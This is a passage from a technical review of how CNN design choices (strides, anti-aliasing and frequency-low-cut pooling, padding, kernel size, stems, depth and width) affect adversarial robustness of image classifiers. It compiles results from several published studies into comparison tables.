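| Network | Clean accuracy, original and modified | PGD accuracy, original and modified |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 70.56%, 77.34% | 36.57%, 41.97% |
| VGG16 | 79.61%, 84.47% | 43.28%, 48.61% |
| ResNet18 | 82.56%, 84.13% | 53.50%, 55.37% |
| PreActResNet18 | 82.58%, 83.92% | 53.05%, 54.64% |

AlexNet and VGG16 gained the most, which Xu and colleagues attribute to the heavier downsampling in their original designs. WideResNet, a wider relative of ResNet, already has the stride pattern of the modified ResNet18, so Xu and colleagues did not expect this change to improve it.

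The gains persist under AutoAttack but are smaller. With ordinary PGD-based adversarial training, ResNet18's AutoAttack accuracy rose from 48.72% to 49.83%, and its clean accuracy by 2 points. AutoAttack accuracy rose by 0.7 to 1.7 points in eight of nine training set-ups on CIFAR-10. It fell by 0.6 points in the other, where the larger maps seem to have made overfitting worse.

Kernel size mattered less than stride. As the kernel grew from 2 × 2 to 3 × 3 to 4 × 4, PGD accuracy fell slightly with the standard strides (53.6%, 53.5% and 53.0%) and rose slightly with the modified ones (54.8%, 55.4% and 55.4%).

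The modified ResNet18 needs about three times as many multiplications per image, because three of its four stages process maps with four times as many positions. Xu and colleagues do not compare it with a wider network that needs the same number of multiplications, so there might be a better way to use the extra computation.

Lower strides also slow the growth of the receptive field, which matters more for larger images. The experiments on ImageNette, a set of photographs in ten classes, used images 128 pixels wide. With strides of 2-2-2-2, ResNet18's PGD accuracy was 47.1%. Lowering the first stride changed it to 46.9%, and lowering the second raised it to 47.8%. VGG19 gained 2.5 points. Average pooling beat max pooling by a wider margin on ImageNette than on CIFAR-10. On ImageNette, ResNet18 reached 47.1% with average pooling and 41.2% with max pooling, while VGG19 reached 39.2% and 32.7%.

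### Why larger maps differ from larger images

These gains need not contradict Simon-Gabriel and colleagues' finding that enlarging an image makes a network more vulnerable. In their experiment, the attacker could change every pixel of the enlarged image separately, whereas lowering a stride enlarges only the feature maps and leaves the attacker with the same 32 × 32 pixels.

Upsampling the image so that each pixel became a 2 × 2 block raised the share of predictions that survived an attack at 8/255 from 55.7% to 57.1%. Xu and colleagues define robustness by adding the perturbation to the original image, so upsampling acts as a fixed first layer of the network. They do not separately confirm that the attacks in the upsampling experiments worked this way.

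For the single neuron from the theory of gradient size, turning each of d input values into four copies gives 4d inputs. An attacker who can change every copy separately then moves the output by ε√(4d) = 2ε√d, twice as much as without upsampling. An attacker who can change only the original image has to change all four copies of a pixel together. Their random weights, each about 1/(2√d) in size, partly cancel and add up to about 2 × 1/(2√d) = 1/√d, so the output moves by ε√d, the same as without upsampling. The two findings are therefore compatible if Xu and colleagues' attacks acted on the original image.

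### How aliasing can help an attacker

Take a row of pixels with a uniform brightness of 0.5, and let an attacker change each pixel by 0.1 in alternating directions:

```
Perturbed row                      0.6  0.4  0.6  0.4  0.6  0.4  0.6  0.4
Every second pixel                 0.6       0.6       0.6       0.6
Blurred, then every second pixel   0.5       0.5       0.5       0.5
```

The average brightness of the row is still 0.5, but sampling it at stride 2 gives a uniform 0.6, or 0.4 if sampling starts one pixel later. The fine pattern has become a change in overall brightness, so later layers receive the same values as if the whole row were really brighter or darker. Blurring with (1, 2, 1)/4 before sampling removes the pattern, because this filter blocks the pattern's frequency of half a cycle per pixel.

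Samples taken at every second pixel can represent only waves of up to a quarter of a cycle per pixel. A faster wave of frequency f is aliased, meaning that it appears in the samples as a wave of frequency 1/2 − f. A frequency of 3/8 becomes 1/8, and a frequency of 1/2, which alternates from pixel to pixel, becomes 0. Averaging pairs of pixels removes this alternating pattern, unlike max pooling, but still passes 38% of the amplitude of a wave at 3/8. *Frequency Pooling* (2021) notes that average pooling limits aliasing better than max pooling or strided convolution.

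In *Aliasing is a Driver of Adversarial Attacks*, Rodríguez-Muñoz and Torralba (2022) constructed an attack by hand against a simple system that computes horizontal differences in brightness with a strided convolution. A fine pattern that changed each pixel by at most 16/255 of the brightness range drastically changed the system's output, although the image looked the same to a person. The attacker sets the pixels that the sampling keeps and uses the others to hide the change.

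In *How Convolutional Neural Networks Deal with Aliasing*, Ribeiro and Schön (2021) found that an image classifier did not prevent aliasing in its intermediate layers, even though it could in principle have learned filters to blur its feature maps before shrinking them.

*FrequencyLowCut Pooling* (Grabinski, Jung and colleagues, 2022) summarises an earlier study by three of its authors, which measured aliasing in the downsampling layers of robust and non-robust models and found less in the adversarially robust ones. This correlation does not show that aliasing causes vulnerability, because adversarial training might reduce both. Changing the downsampling directly is a better test.

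### Reducing aliasing throughout the network

Rodríguez-Muñoz and Torralba blurred the feature maps around every downsampling step. They also changed the ReLUs, which can create new high frequencies by cutting off negative values. Their version upsamples the map, applies the ReLU and blurs the result. It also shifts each channel so that the ReLU leaves at least 60% of its values intact.

These are their results for ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 under 20-step PGD, with ℓ∞ budgets apparently in units of 1/255:

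| Network | Clean | ε = 2 | ε = 4 | ε = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 93.6% | 11.7% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Ordinary training, blurred input image | 90.8% | 29.7% | 4.0% | 0.0% |
| Ordinary training, anti-aliased throughout | 87.4% | 61.7% | 25.7% | 5.7% |
| Adversarial training | 83.6% | 74.7% | 63.9% | 42.1% |
| Adversarial training, first two of five blocks anti-aliased | 83.0% | 74.2% | 62.6% | 39.5% |

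With ordinary training, accuracy under attack at ε = 2 rises by 50 points, while clean accuracy falls by 6. On Tiny ImageNet, the gain and the loss are both 18 points. The changes to downsampling alone do not account for these gains. Blurring without the shifted ReLUs was much less effective on ResNet-50, and the shift also makes the network closer to linear, which may help for reasons unrelated to aliasing.

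Adversarial training removes anti-aliasing's advantage against ℓ∞ attacks. At ε = 8, adding anti-aliasing to adversarial training lowered PGD accuracy by 1.0 to 3.3 points across both architectures and both datasets.

Rodríguez-Muñoz and Torralba instead emphasise a large gain against ℓ2 attacks, but some of it looks like gradient masking. For their adversarially trained, anti-aliased ResNet-50 on Tiny ImageNet, quadrupling the ℓ2 budget lowered accuracy under single-step attacks only from 56.3% to 54.4%. Without anti-aliasing, the same increase lowered accuracy from 48.4% to 32.8%. They argue that masking is not a concern because their layers are differentiable and behave identically in training and testing, but a differentiable network can still have gradients that are useless to an attacker. They did not run AutoAttack.

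### Frequency-low-cut pooling

Some aliasing remains after blurring with a small filter, which has no sharp cut-off. Grabinski and colleagues therefore shrink the feature maps in the frequency domain. For a 32 × 32 map, frequency-low-cut (FLC) pooling works as follows:

1. A Fourier transform converts the map into 32 × 32 frequency coefficients.
2. The layer keeps the 16 × 16 coefficients with the lowest frequencies and discards the rest.
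3. An inverse transform turns these into a 16 × 16 map.

In the row of alternating pixels, the layer keeps the average of 0.5 and discards the pattern. The layer has no weights and no settings to tune. It has the same effect as applying a filter as wide as the whole map and then sampling at stride 2.

With ordinary training, FLC pooling barely changed adversarial robustness. In a PreAct-ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, it raised PGD accuracy at 1/255 from 7.2% to 10.0% and lowered clean accuracy from 95.1% to 94.7%. It had a larger effect on stability under image shifts, raising the share of predictions that stayed the same from 86.5% to 94.5%. If aliasing during downsampling were a main cause of adversarial examples, removing it should have improved robustness much more. Grabinski and colleagues also conclude that removing aliasing is not enough without adversarial training.

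### Catastrophic overfitting

Adversarial training with FGSM needs several times less compute than with PGD, but it can fail suddenly. At some point in training, the network's accuracy under PGD collapses, often to nearly zero, even though it still classifies FGSM examples correctly. Researchers call this catastrophic overfitting. The network has learned to withstand the perturbations that FGSM produces at the training budget, but others within that budget still fool it.

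Grabinski and colleagues observed that aliasing increased when this happened, and tested whether better downsampling would prevent it. They trained PreAct-ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with FGSM at 8/255 and attacked it at the same budget:

| Downsampling | Clean | FGSM | PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 90.81% | 90.37% | 0.16% | 0.00% |
| Standard, with early stopping | 82.88% | 61.71% | 11.82% | 3.76% |
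| Blurring before sampling | 86.24% | 78.36% | 1.33% | 0.06% |
| Blurring with learned filters | 90.35% | 77.39% | 0.23% | 0.00% |
| Wavelet pooling | 85.02% | 64.16% | 12.13% | 5.92% |
| FLC pooling | 84.81% | 58.25% | 38.41% | 36.69% |

Early stopping means ending training when accuracy under a multi-step attack starts to drop. Wavelet pooling uses a wavelet transform to separate coarse from fine detail and keeps the coarse, low-frequency part.

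Only FLC pooling prevented the collapse. The same was true of the larger WideResNet-28-10, where accuracy under AutoAttack was 38.4% with FLC pooling and 28.5% with early stopping. Gradient masking is an unlikely explanation for the PreAct-ResNet-18 result, because AutoAttack fooled the network on few images that PGD had not. At a perturbation size of 1/255, accuracy was 81.4% under the gradient-free Square Attack and 80.6% under the full AutoAttack.

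FLC pooling also helped on CIFAR-100, where none of the networks overfitted catastrophically, so preventing that collapse explains only part of its benefit. It raised AutoAttack accuracy from 11.1% to 15.4% and clean accuracy from 51.9% to 54.7%. The results on CINIC-10, a larger dataset with the same ten classes as CIFAR-10, are harder to trust. Accuracy with FLC pooling was 49.6% under AutoAttack but only 36.3% under PGD, although AutoAttack should be the stronger test. Grabinski and colleagues suggest that AutoAttack is less effective on that dataset.

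FLC pooling makes fast training usable, but the result does not match the best slower training. An epoch took 35 seconds with FLC pooling and 115 seconds with PGD training. The FLC pooling paper's comparison of training times lists an AutoAttack accuracy of 38.4% for the network with FLC pooling and 40.4% for the PGD-trained one. However, 38.4% is the accuracy under PGD attack in the table above, so the 40.4% may also be accuracy under PGD attack. Xu and colleagues' standard ResNet18 had 48.7% accuracy under AutoAttack after PGD training, though with a different training schedule.

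On ImageNet, a ResNet-50 with FLC pooling and FGSM training had 63.5% clean accuracy and 27.3% robust accuracy at 4/255. An earlier FGSM-trained model from another group had 55.6% clean accuracy and 26.2% robust accuracy. Two models that other groups trained with attacks that take more computation had clean accuracy similar to the FLC network's and robust accuracies of 29.2% and 35.0%. These models differ in more than their pooling, so the comparisons don't isolate its effect.

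FLC pooling discards fine detail as well as preventing aliasing, so either effect could explain why it prevents catastrophic overfitting. *Catastrophic overfitting can be induced with discriminative non-robust features* (2022) separated the two by keeping the networks' usual downsampling and training them with FGSM on CIFAR-10 images without their highest frequencies. Removing a few high-frequency components prevented the collapse at 8/255. The paper also found that the features responsible for catastrophic overfitting do not always involve very high frequencies or aliasing, so no anti-aliasing layer is guaranteed to prevent it.

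FLC pooling's sharp frequency cut-off also makes values ripple near edges in the feature map. *Fix your downsampling ASAP!* (2023) reports that FLC pooling is free of aliasing but still prone to these spectral leakage artifacts, and proposes a downsampling layer that avoids both.

### Padding

Padding affects the values at the border of a feature map as well as its size. If a 3 × 3 kernel averages its inputs and the map has a uniform value of 0.9 and one pixel of zero padding, the output is 0.9 in the interior, 0.6 along the sides and 0.4 in the corners. The zeros count as dark pixels, so the padding creates an edge that is not in the image.

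*On the Interplay of Convolutional Padding and Adversarial Robustness* (Gavrikov and Keuper, 2023) shows that adversarial perturbations often have anomalies at the image boundaries, where padding is added. These anomalies suggest that attacks exploit the border, but they do not by themselves show that a network with different padding would be harder to fool.

Downsampling makes padding more important. With 3 × 3 kernels, the outputs in the outermost ring of a feature map are computed partly from padded values. That ring contains 12% of the positions in a 32 × 32 map, 44% in an 8 × 8 map and 75% in a 4 × 4 map. When Xu and colleagues lowered a stride in ResNet18, they therefore also reduced the influence of padding on the last stage. Their experiments do not separate this effect from the effect of averaging over a larger map, but repeating them with another kind of padding could separate the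 two.

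## Architecture comparisons under adversarial training

When researchers adversarially train every network they compare, larger kernels add little robustness beyond what their extra parameters would add elsewhere. On ImageNet, shrinking the image more gradually in the first layers can raise robustness by up to about three percentage points, and making the network deeper and narrower helps about as much. More training data and a better training recipe can add ten to twenty points.

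### The main comparisons

Peng, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *RobArch*, adversarially trained more than 150 networks on ImageNet, starting from ResNet-50. They kept most candidates close to its 26 million parameters, because larger networks tend to be more robust whatever their design. The same group extended the work in *Robust Principles* (Peng, Xu and colleagues, 2023). Huang, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting Residual Networks for Adversarial Robustness*, trained over 1,200 networks on smaller images. Singh, Croce and Hein (2023), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet*, compared fewer designs but trained them for longer and with stronger attacks. All the budgets in this table are in ℓ∞:

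| Study | Images | Attack used in training | Attack used in testing | Held roughly equal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *RobArch* and *Robust Principles*, single changes | ImageNet | FGSM, 5/255 | 10-step PGD, 4/255 | Parameters |
| Huang and colleagues | CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, Tiny ImageNet | PGD with 7 or 10 steps, 8/255 | PGD and AutoAttack, 8/255 | Operations per image, when comparing depth with width |
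| Singh and colleagues | ImageNet | 2-step PGD with automatic step size, 4/255 | AutoAttack, 4/255 | Parameters and operations |

Training with FGSM is fast enough for large sweeps, but it can change how architectures rank. *RobArch* retrained three of its networks with the slower standard method and found the same order, but all three were variants of ResNet-50. ConvNeXt-T, a more modern convolutional network, had only 10.5% accuracy under PGD after FGSM training, while Singh and colleagues trained the same architecture to 48.6% under AutoAttack. *RobArch*'s sweep is therefore more reliable for small changes to ResNet-50 than for comparing families of networks.

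Most networks in the sweep were trained only once. *Robust Principles* trained five networks three times each, and the standard deviation of PGD accuracy at 4/255 ranged from 0.10 to 0.31 points. Differences of a few tenths of a point are therefore too small to interpret.

### Larger kernels in the residual blocks

Each of ResNet-50's 16 residual blocks contains one 3 × 3 convolution. *RobArch* enlarged these kernels and left the first layer unchanged. The table adds three networks with 3 × 3 kernels that had the same training:

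| Network | Parameters (millions) | Clean accuracy | PGD accuracy, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, 3 × 3 kernels | 25.6 | 56.09% | 30.43% |
| ResNet-50, 5 × 5 kernels | 45.7 | 56.73% | 32.77% |
| ResNet-50, 7 × 7 kernels | 75.9 | 59.70% | 34.67% |
| ResNet-101 (deeper) | 45 | 58.04% | 33.90% |
| ResNet-152 (deeper still) | 60 | 61.55% | 35.85% |
| WideResNet50-2 (more filters) | 69 | 60.66% | 34.10% |

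Going from 3 × 3 to 7 × 7 kernels raises robust accuracy by 4.2 points and clean accuracy by 3.6, but triples the number of parameters. ResNet-101 is the same size as the network with 5 × 5 kernels and does better on both measures. ResNet-152 also does better on both than the network with 7 × 7 kernels, with 16 million fewer parameters. For the same number of added parameters, larger kernels therefore improve robustness less than more layers do, and about as much as more filters.

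A more direct test gives a similar result. Peng and colleagues started from an improved network of 26 million parameters and enlarged it to about 46 million in three ways. They then enlarged the best of these to about 104 million:

| Network | Clean accuracy | PGD accuracy, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Starting network, 26 million | 62.27% | 39.88% |
| 5 × 5 kernels, 46 million | 63.82% | 41.00% |
| More filters, 46 million | 63.52% | 41.43% |
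| More layers, 46 million | 64.40% | 42.06% |
| More layers, then 7 × 7 kernels, 104 million | 64.08% | 40.70% |
| More layers, then more filters, 104 million | 66.08% | 43.81% |

In the last step, the 7 × 7 kernels made the network less robust than it had been at less than half the size.

Peng and colleagues suspect that a larger receptive field helps the attacker and that the extra parameters usually hide this effect. They point to dilated kernels, which spread the same nine weights over a larger area. With a dilation of 2, PGD accuracy fell from 30.4% to 28.4%, and clean accuracy fell by 3.1 points. This only weakly supports their explanation, because a dilated kernel also skips the pixels between its weights, which could itself harm the network.

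On CIFAR-10, the effect of kernel size depends strongly on training. Gavrikov and Keuper, in their study of padding, trained ResNet-20 with four kernel sizes, using either ordinary training or FGSM-based adversarial training with early stopping. These are averages over ten runs with zero padding. The budgets appear to be 1/255 after ordinary training and 8/255 after adversarial training:

| Kernels | Ordinary training, clean | Ordinary training, AutoAttack | Adversarial training, clean | Adversarial training, AutoAttack |
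|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 3 | 90.26% | 8.52% | 71.84% | 36.88% |
| 5 × 5 | 90.14% | 17.69% | 73.72% | 37.48% |
| 7 × 7 | 89.36% | 29.06% | 73.86% | 37.42% |
| 9 × 9 | 88.22% | 39.18% | 73.51% | 37.49% |

With ordinary training, the largest kernels add 31 points of robust accuracy against very small perturbations and reduce clean accuracy by 2 points. With adversarial training they add 0.6 points, although a 9 × 9 kernel has nine times as many weights as a 3 × 3 one. This difference follows from the frequency argument, because adversarial training already shifts a network towards low frequencies.

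Gavrikov and Keuper also report that Huang and colleagues found that larger kernels did not make their residual networks more robust. ConvNeXt, which has 7 × 7 kernels in its blocks, comes closest to a large-kernel network in these comparisons. It was among the most robust convolutional networks that Singh and colleagues tested, but it differs from a ResNet in so many ways that its results can't be attributed to kernel size.

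Padding mattered more than kernel size in Gavrikov and Keuper's adversarially trained networks. With 3 × 3 kernels, accuracy under AutoAttack was 36.9% when the border was padded with zeros, 36.8% with a mirror image of the border, 35.9% with copies of the outermost pixels, and 32.1% with pixels from the opposite edge. The perturbation anomalies at the border therefore do not show that zero padding is a poor choice.

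Gavrikov and Keuper nevertheless argue that AutoAttack favours zero padding because zero-padded networks resist its first attack well. The order of the attacks should not matter, since an image counts as robust only if all of them fail.

### Small kernels in the first layer

The first layers of a network, which read the image and usually shrink it, are its stem. ResNet-50's stem is a 7 × 7 convolution with stride 2, followed by a max pool with stride 2. Changing only the size of that convolution's kernels gave these results in *RobArch*:

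| Kernels in the stem | Clean accuracy | PGD accuracy, 2/255 | PGD accuracy, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 3 | 38.93% | 0.46% | 0.55% |
| 5 × 5 | 59.59% | 0.38% | 0.09% |
| 7 × 7 (standard) | 56.09% | 42.66% | 30.43% |
| 9 × 9 | 55.75% | 43.00% | 31.19% |

The networks with 3 × 3 and 5 × 5 kernels have almost no robustness. Peng and colleagues attribute this to overfitting to FGSM, which low-frequency pooling prevented on CIFAR-10. The network with 5 × 5 kernels has higher clean accuracy than the standard network, as often happens when networks overfit to FGSM.

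The collapsed runs show that FGSM training is fragile and that changing the stem can trigger a collapse, not that small kernels in the first layer make a network easy to fool. In the same study, stems that cut the image into patches had 2 × 2 or 4 × 4 kernels and trained normally. Singh and colleagues used two 3 × 3 convolutions as a stem, trained with two attack steps instead of one, and got some of their best results. In Suresh and colleagues' ImageNet experiment with an enlarged first layer, the ordinary baseline probably collapsed in a similar way.

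With the two failed runs excluded, the evidence for large stem kernels is weak. Enlarging the kernel from 7 × 7 to 9 × 9 raised PGD accuracy by 0.8 points and lowered clean accuracy by 0.3 points.

### Patches or overlapping convolutions

A patchify stem is the first layer of a vision transformer, a convolution whose stride equals its kernel size. ConvNeXt adopted it with 4 × 4 patches. *RobArch* reports that such a stem makes ResNet-50 slightly more robust, while *Robust Principles* recommends convolutional stems over patchify stems. The two papers seem to disagree, but their figures for the patchify stems are identical. They differ in what they compare the patches with. All these networks had FGSM training:

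| Stem | Clean accuracy | PGD accuracy, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|
| 7 × 7 convolution, stride 2, then max pool (standard) | 56.05% | 30.59% |
| Same, with max pool removed | 56.03% | 32.86% |
| Same, with max pool replaced by a stride of 2 in the first block | 57.08% | 33.08% |
| 4 × 4 patches, stride 4 | 55.40% | 31.68% |
| 2 × 2 patches, stride 2 | 56.38% | 31.91% |
| 4 × 4 kernels, stride 3 | 55.75% | 32.41% |
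| 4 × 4 kernels, stride 2 | 56.58% | 32.83% |
| 4 × 4 kernels, stride 1 | 56.72% | 33.20% |

The 4 × 4 patches are 1.1 points more robust than the standard stem but 1.4 points less robust than the stem without a max pool. *Robust Principles* calls the stem without a max pool postponed downsampling, because the network doesn't halve the image a second time until the first residual block.

This also compares max pooling with strided convolution, which does better by 2.5 points. Matoba and colleagues had found max pooling equal or better on small images, but they used ordinary training and attacked only with FGSM.

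Removing the max pool without adding a stride elsewhere doubles the width of every later feature map, which roughly quadruples the computation. The resulting network was no more robust than one with postponed downsampling. Most of the gain therefore seems to come from how the network first shrinks the image, and larger maps in later stages add nothing measurable here. Xu and colleagues did find larger maps helpful on CIFAR-10, where the standard ResNet18 ends with maps only 4 pixels wide.

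Shrinking the feature maps further does some harm. ResNet-50 has four stages with 3, 4, 6 and 3 blocks. A variant in *RobArch* moves the last block into a fifth stage, which halves the feature maps again. PGD accuracy fell from 30.4% to 29.9% and clean accuracy from 56.1% to 53.7%, despite 4 million extra parameters. Other five-stage networks did worse, but they also had fewer blocks.

*Robust Principles* explains the advantage of convolutional stems by their smaller stride and their overlapping windows. Its experiment with 4 × 4 kernels can't separate the two, since reducing the stride from 4 to 1 also increases the overlap. Singh and colleagues varied them separately in the stem of ConvNeXt-T. Their budgets were 4/255 in ℓ∞, 2 in ℓ2 and 75 in ℓ1, the sum of the absolute changes to all pixels. They trained only against ℓ∞ attacks, so the last two columns show resistance to attacks that the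 networks had not met:

| Stem convolutions | Clean | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | ℓ1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4, stride 4 (patches) | 71.0% | 46.5% | 38.1% | 14.9% |
| 7 × 7, stride 4 | 69.8% | 46.6% | 38.4% | 17.6% |
| 7 × 7, stride 4, then 3 × 3, stride 1 | 67.5% | 43.6% | 37.9% | 15.7% |
| 7 × 7, stride 2, then 3 × 3, stride 2 | 69.6% | 47.6% | 38.8% | 18.7% |
| 5 × 5, stride 2, then 3 × 3, stride 2 | 70.2% | 47.4% | 44.2% | 21.2% |
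| 3 × 3, stride 2, then 3 × 3, stride 2 | 69.5% | 46.2% | 47.8% | 27.7% |

At stride 4, enlarging the kernels from 4 × 4 to 7 × 7 makes their windows overlap but doesn't change ℓ∞ robustness. With 7 × 7 kernels, two layers of stride 2 do 4 points better than a layer of stride 4 followed by one of stride 1. This suggests that stride matters more than overlap.

However, the patchify network started from weights that already classified clean images well, while the networks with other stems started from random weights. When Singh and colleagues gave those networks good starting weights too, their ℓ∞ accuracies became very similar. The differences between the last two rows also became negligible on every measure, so the table does not show that 3 × 3 kernels are better than 5 × 5.

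Singh and colleagues chose the design with two 3 × 3 convolutions for ConvNeXt-T. They also tested a vision transformer (ViT-S) and an intermediate network (Isotropic ConvNeXt-S), both of which normally use 16 × 16 patches, with a stem of four convolutions of stride 2. These are the results after 300 epochs of adversarial training, with the patchify stem first in each cell and the convolutional stem second:

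| Network | Clean | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | ℓ1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-T | 72.4%, 72.7% | 48.6%, 49.5% | 38.0%, 48.4% | 14.9%, 24.5% |
| Isotropic ConvNeXt-S | 69.0%, 70.2% | 44.2%, 45.9% | 36.6%, 49.2% | 14.9%, 27.9% |
| ViT-S | 69.2%, 72.5% | 44.0%, 48.1% | 37.5%, 50.4% | 15.1%, 26.7% |

The convolutional stem improves every figure. The ℓ∞ gain is larger for the networks that would otherwise reduce the image sixteenfold in one step. For ConvNeXt the gain is under one point, and in the larger versions, ConvNeXt-S and ConvNeXt-B, it is 0.1 points or less, which is at most five of the 5,000 test images.

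The gains against ℓ2 and ℓ1 attacks are much larger, about 10 points or more. Different starting weights do not explain these gains, because ConvNeXt-T gained 11 points against ℓ2 attacks even when both versions started from random weights. Singh and colleagues do not identify the cause.

The patchify stem was much easier to fool in ℓ2, even though its worst-case ℓ2 bound would be better if the weight norms were equal. Its windows do not overlap, so its overlap factor is 1, while two 3 × 3 convolutions with stride 2 have a combined factor of up to 4.

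Singh and colleagues also tested their networks on larger images than those used in training. For ConvNeXt-B, increasing the image size from 224 to 256 pixels raised clean accuracy from 75.9% to 76.9% and AutoAttack accuracy at 4/255 from 56.1% to 57.3%. The theory of gradient size predicts that extra pixels help an ℓ∞ attacker, but here the gain in accuracy outweighed that effect. At a budget of 8/255, robust accuracy rose from 30.4% at 224 pixels to 31.0% at 256, but fell to 27.9% at 320.

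### Number of filters and depth

Adding filters to ResNet-50's stem improved both PGD and clean accuracy with few extra parameters. PGD accuracy was 29.7% with 32 filters, 30.4% with the standard 64 and 32.1% with 96, and each step added fewer than about 10,000 parameters. A 7 × 7 kernel on three colour channels has 147 weights, so all 96 filters can be linearly independent, unlike most of the 256 filters that Suresh and colleagues used in a 3 × 3 layer.

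Gains from separate architecture changes do not simply add up. Postponing downsampling raised PGD accuracy by 2.5 points on its own, and using 96 stem filters raised it by 1.5 points on its own. In *Robust Principles*, the two together raised the PGD accuracy of an already deeper and narrower ResNet-50 by only 1.0 point.

Huang and colleagues tested 512 combinations of stage widths in a three-stage residual network on CIFAR-10 and found no substantial correlation between total width and robustness. The distribution of filters mattered more, and the most robust networks had relatively few in the last stage. In a similar test of 343 combinations of depths, networks with a shallower last stage also tended to be more robust.

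They then compared depth with width at equal numbers of operations per image. Let D be the total number of blocks and W the sum of the stages' widening factors, where a widening factor is a stage's number of filters divided by that of a basic ResNet. Robust accuracy rose with D/(D + W) up to about 0.7 and then fell quickly. WRN-28-10, a common network for adversarial training, has three stages, each with 4 blocks and a widening factor of 10, so its ratio is 12/(12 + 30) = 0.29. Their network for the same amount of computation has 14, 14 and 7 blocks with widening factors of 5, 7 and 3, so its ratio is 35/(35 + 15) = 0.7. The 0.7 figure depends on the units for depth and width, so it applies only to this family of networks.

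Huang and colleagues combined this rule with a redesigned residual block in their RobustResNets. The table gives averages over three runs on CIFAR-10 with TRADES:

| Network | Parameters (millions) | Operations (billions) | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-28-10 | 36.5 | 5.2 | 84.62% | 51.66% |
| WRN-34-12 | 66.5 | 9.6 | 84.93% | 51.97% |
| WRN-46-14 | 128 | 18.6 | 85.22% | 52.63% |
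| WRN-70-16 | 267 | 38.8 | 85.51% | 52.80% |
| WRN-34-R | 68.1 | 19.1 | 85.80% | 53.23% |
| RobustResNet-A1 | 19.2 | 5.1 | 85.46% | 54.42% |
| RobustResNet-A4 | 147 | 39.4 | 87.10% | 56.29% |

Making a standard network seven times larger, from WRN-28-10 to WRN-70-16, adds 1.1 points of robust accuracy. The redesign adds 2.8 points with the same amount of computation as WRN-28-10 and about half its parameters. Huang and colleagues attribute roughly 2 points to how depth and width are distributed and roughly 3 to the new block, although the two gains overlap. They offer no theoretical explanation for the advantage of deep, narrow networks.

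WRN-34-R comes from Hanxun Huang and colleagues (2021), who found that reducing the capacity of the last stage improves robustness. It beats WRN-34-12, a network of the same size, by 1.3 points, but needs twice the computation because more of its filters work on large feature maps. It beats WRN-46-14, which needs about the same computation as WRN-34-R, by 0.6 points.

The ImageNet sweeps also favour deep, narrow networks. *Robust Principles* divides each stage's number of filters by its number of blocks and averages the result over all stages except the last. The best networks had average ratios between 7.5 and 13.5, compared with 32 for ResNet-50. These comparisons hold the number of parameters fixed, but not the amount of computation. According to Singh and colleagues' figures, the finished RobArch-S network needs 6.3 billion operations per image and ResNet-50 needs 4.1 billion, so extra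 computation may account for part of RobArch-S's advantage. FGSM training also collapsed when Peng and colleagues made the network too deep and narrow.

The case against width may depend on how strongly training penalises changes in prediction. Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Do Wider Neural Networks Really Help Adversarial Robustness?*, argue that with fixed training settings, wider networks have higher clean accuracy but less stable predictions under attack. They recommend a stronger penalty for wider networks. Huang and colleagues used the same TRADES penalty for every network, so their experiments may underestimate how robust wide networks can be.

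### Whether clean and robust accuracy rise together

In most of these comparisons, adversarial training produced clean accuracy and robustness that rose together. More layers, more filters, later downsampling and larger kernels in the blocks all raised both on ImageNet, as did the RobustResNets on CIFAR-10. With ordinary training, larger kernels increased robustness but lowered clean accuracy.

There are exceptions. The 4 × 4 patches raised ResNet-50's PGD accuracy by 1.1 points but lowered its clean accuracy by 0.7. With standard adversarial training on CIFAR-100, the redesigned WRN-28-10 in *Robust Principles* gained 1.5 points under AutoAttack but lost 1.4 on clean images.

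The budget used in training still involves a trade-off. *RobArch* trained ResNet-50 with FGSM at three budgets:

| Training budget | Clean accuracy | PGD, 2/255 | PGD, 4/255 | PGD, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5/255 | 60.04% | 43.06% | 25.34% | 6.49% |
| 5/255 | 56.09% | 42.66% | 30.43% | 12.61% |
| 7.5/255 | 49.80% | 36.86% | 26.95% | 13.87% |

Raising the training budget from 2.5/255 to 5/255 raises accuracy under 4/255 attacks by 5.1 points and lowers clean accuracy by 4.0 points. A design that raises both accuracies at the same training budget therefore improves the trade-off between them.

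### Architecture compared with data, size and training

*Robust Principles* combined four changes: a deeper and narrower network, a convolutional stem, a module that rescales each channel, and a smooth replacement for the ReLU. On ResNet-50, these raised PGD accuracy on ImageNet from 30.6% to 39.7%. The depth, width and stem changes, which are the kinds of settings this report covers, contributed 4.3 of the 9.1 points, and the other two changes contributed the rest.

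The group also applied the changes to wide residual networks on CIFAR-10, with and without extra training images from a generative model. Each cell gives AutoAttack accuracy at 8/255 for the original network and then for the redesigned one:

| Network | No generated images | 1 million generated images | 50 million generated images |
|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-28-10 | 48.45%, 51.96% | 61.66%, 65.11% | not reported |
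| WRN-34-12 | 49.35%, 51.78% | 62.83%, 65.71% | not reported |
| WRN-70-16 | 50.19%, 52.13% | 65.02%, 66.33% | 70.69%, 71.07% |

For WRN-70-16, the generated images and the training method used with them add 20.5 points. The redesign adds 1.9 points without generated images, 1.3 with a million and 0.4 with 50 million. It can still save a lot of computation, because with a million generated images the redesigned WRN-28-10 matches the original WRN-70-16, which has about seven times as many parameters.

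Training matters as much on ImageNet. Singh and colleagues raised ConvNeXt-T's AutoAttack accuracy from 37.1% to 48.6% without changing the architecture. Starting from a network already trained on clean images added 4.5 points, stronger data augmentation (random changes to the training images) added 4.9, and training for 300 epochs instead of 50 added 2.1. At 50 epochs, going from ConvNeXt-T to ConvNeXt-B, which has three times as many parameters, added 7.8 points. The new stem added 0.5 to 1.0 points to ConvNeXt-T's accuracy, depending on the training recipe.

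Size and data also matter on RobustBench, a public leaderboard based on AutoAttack. In December 2022, RobustResNet-A1 ranked seventh for CIFAR-10, behind six models all using WRN-70-16 or the deeper WRN-106-16. In 2023, *Robust Principles* reported the top result, 71.07%, with its redesigned WRN-70-16 and 50 million generated images.

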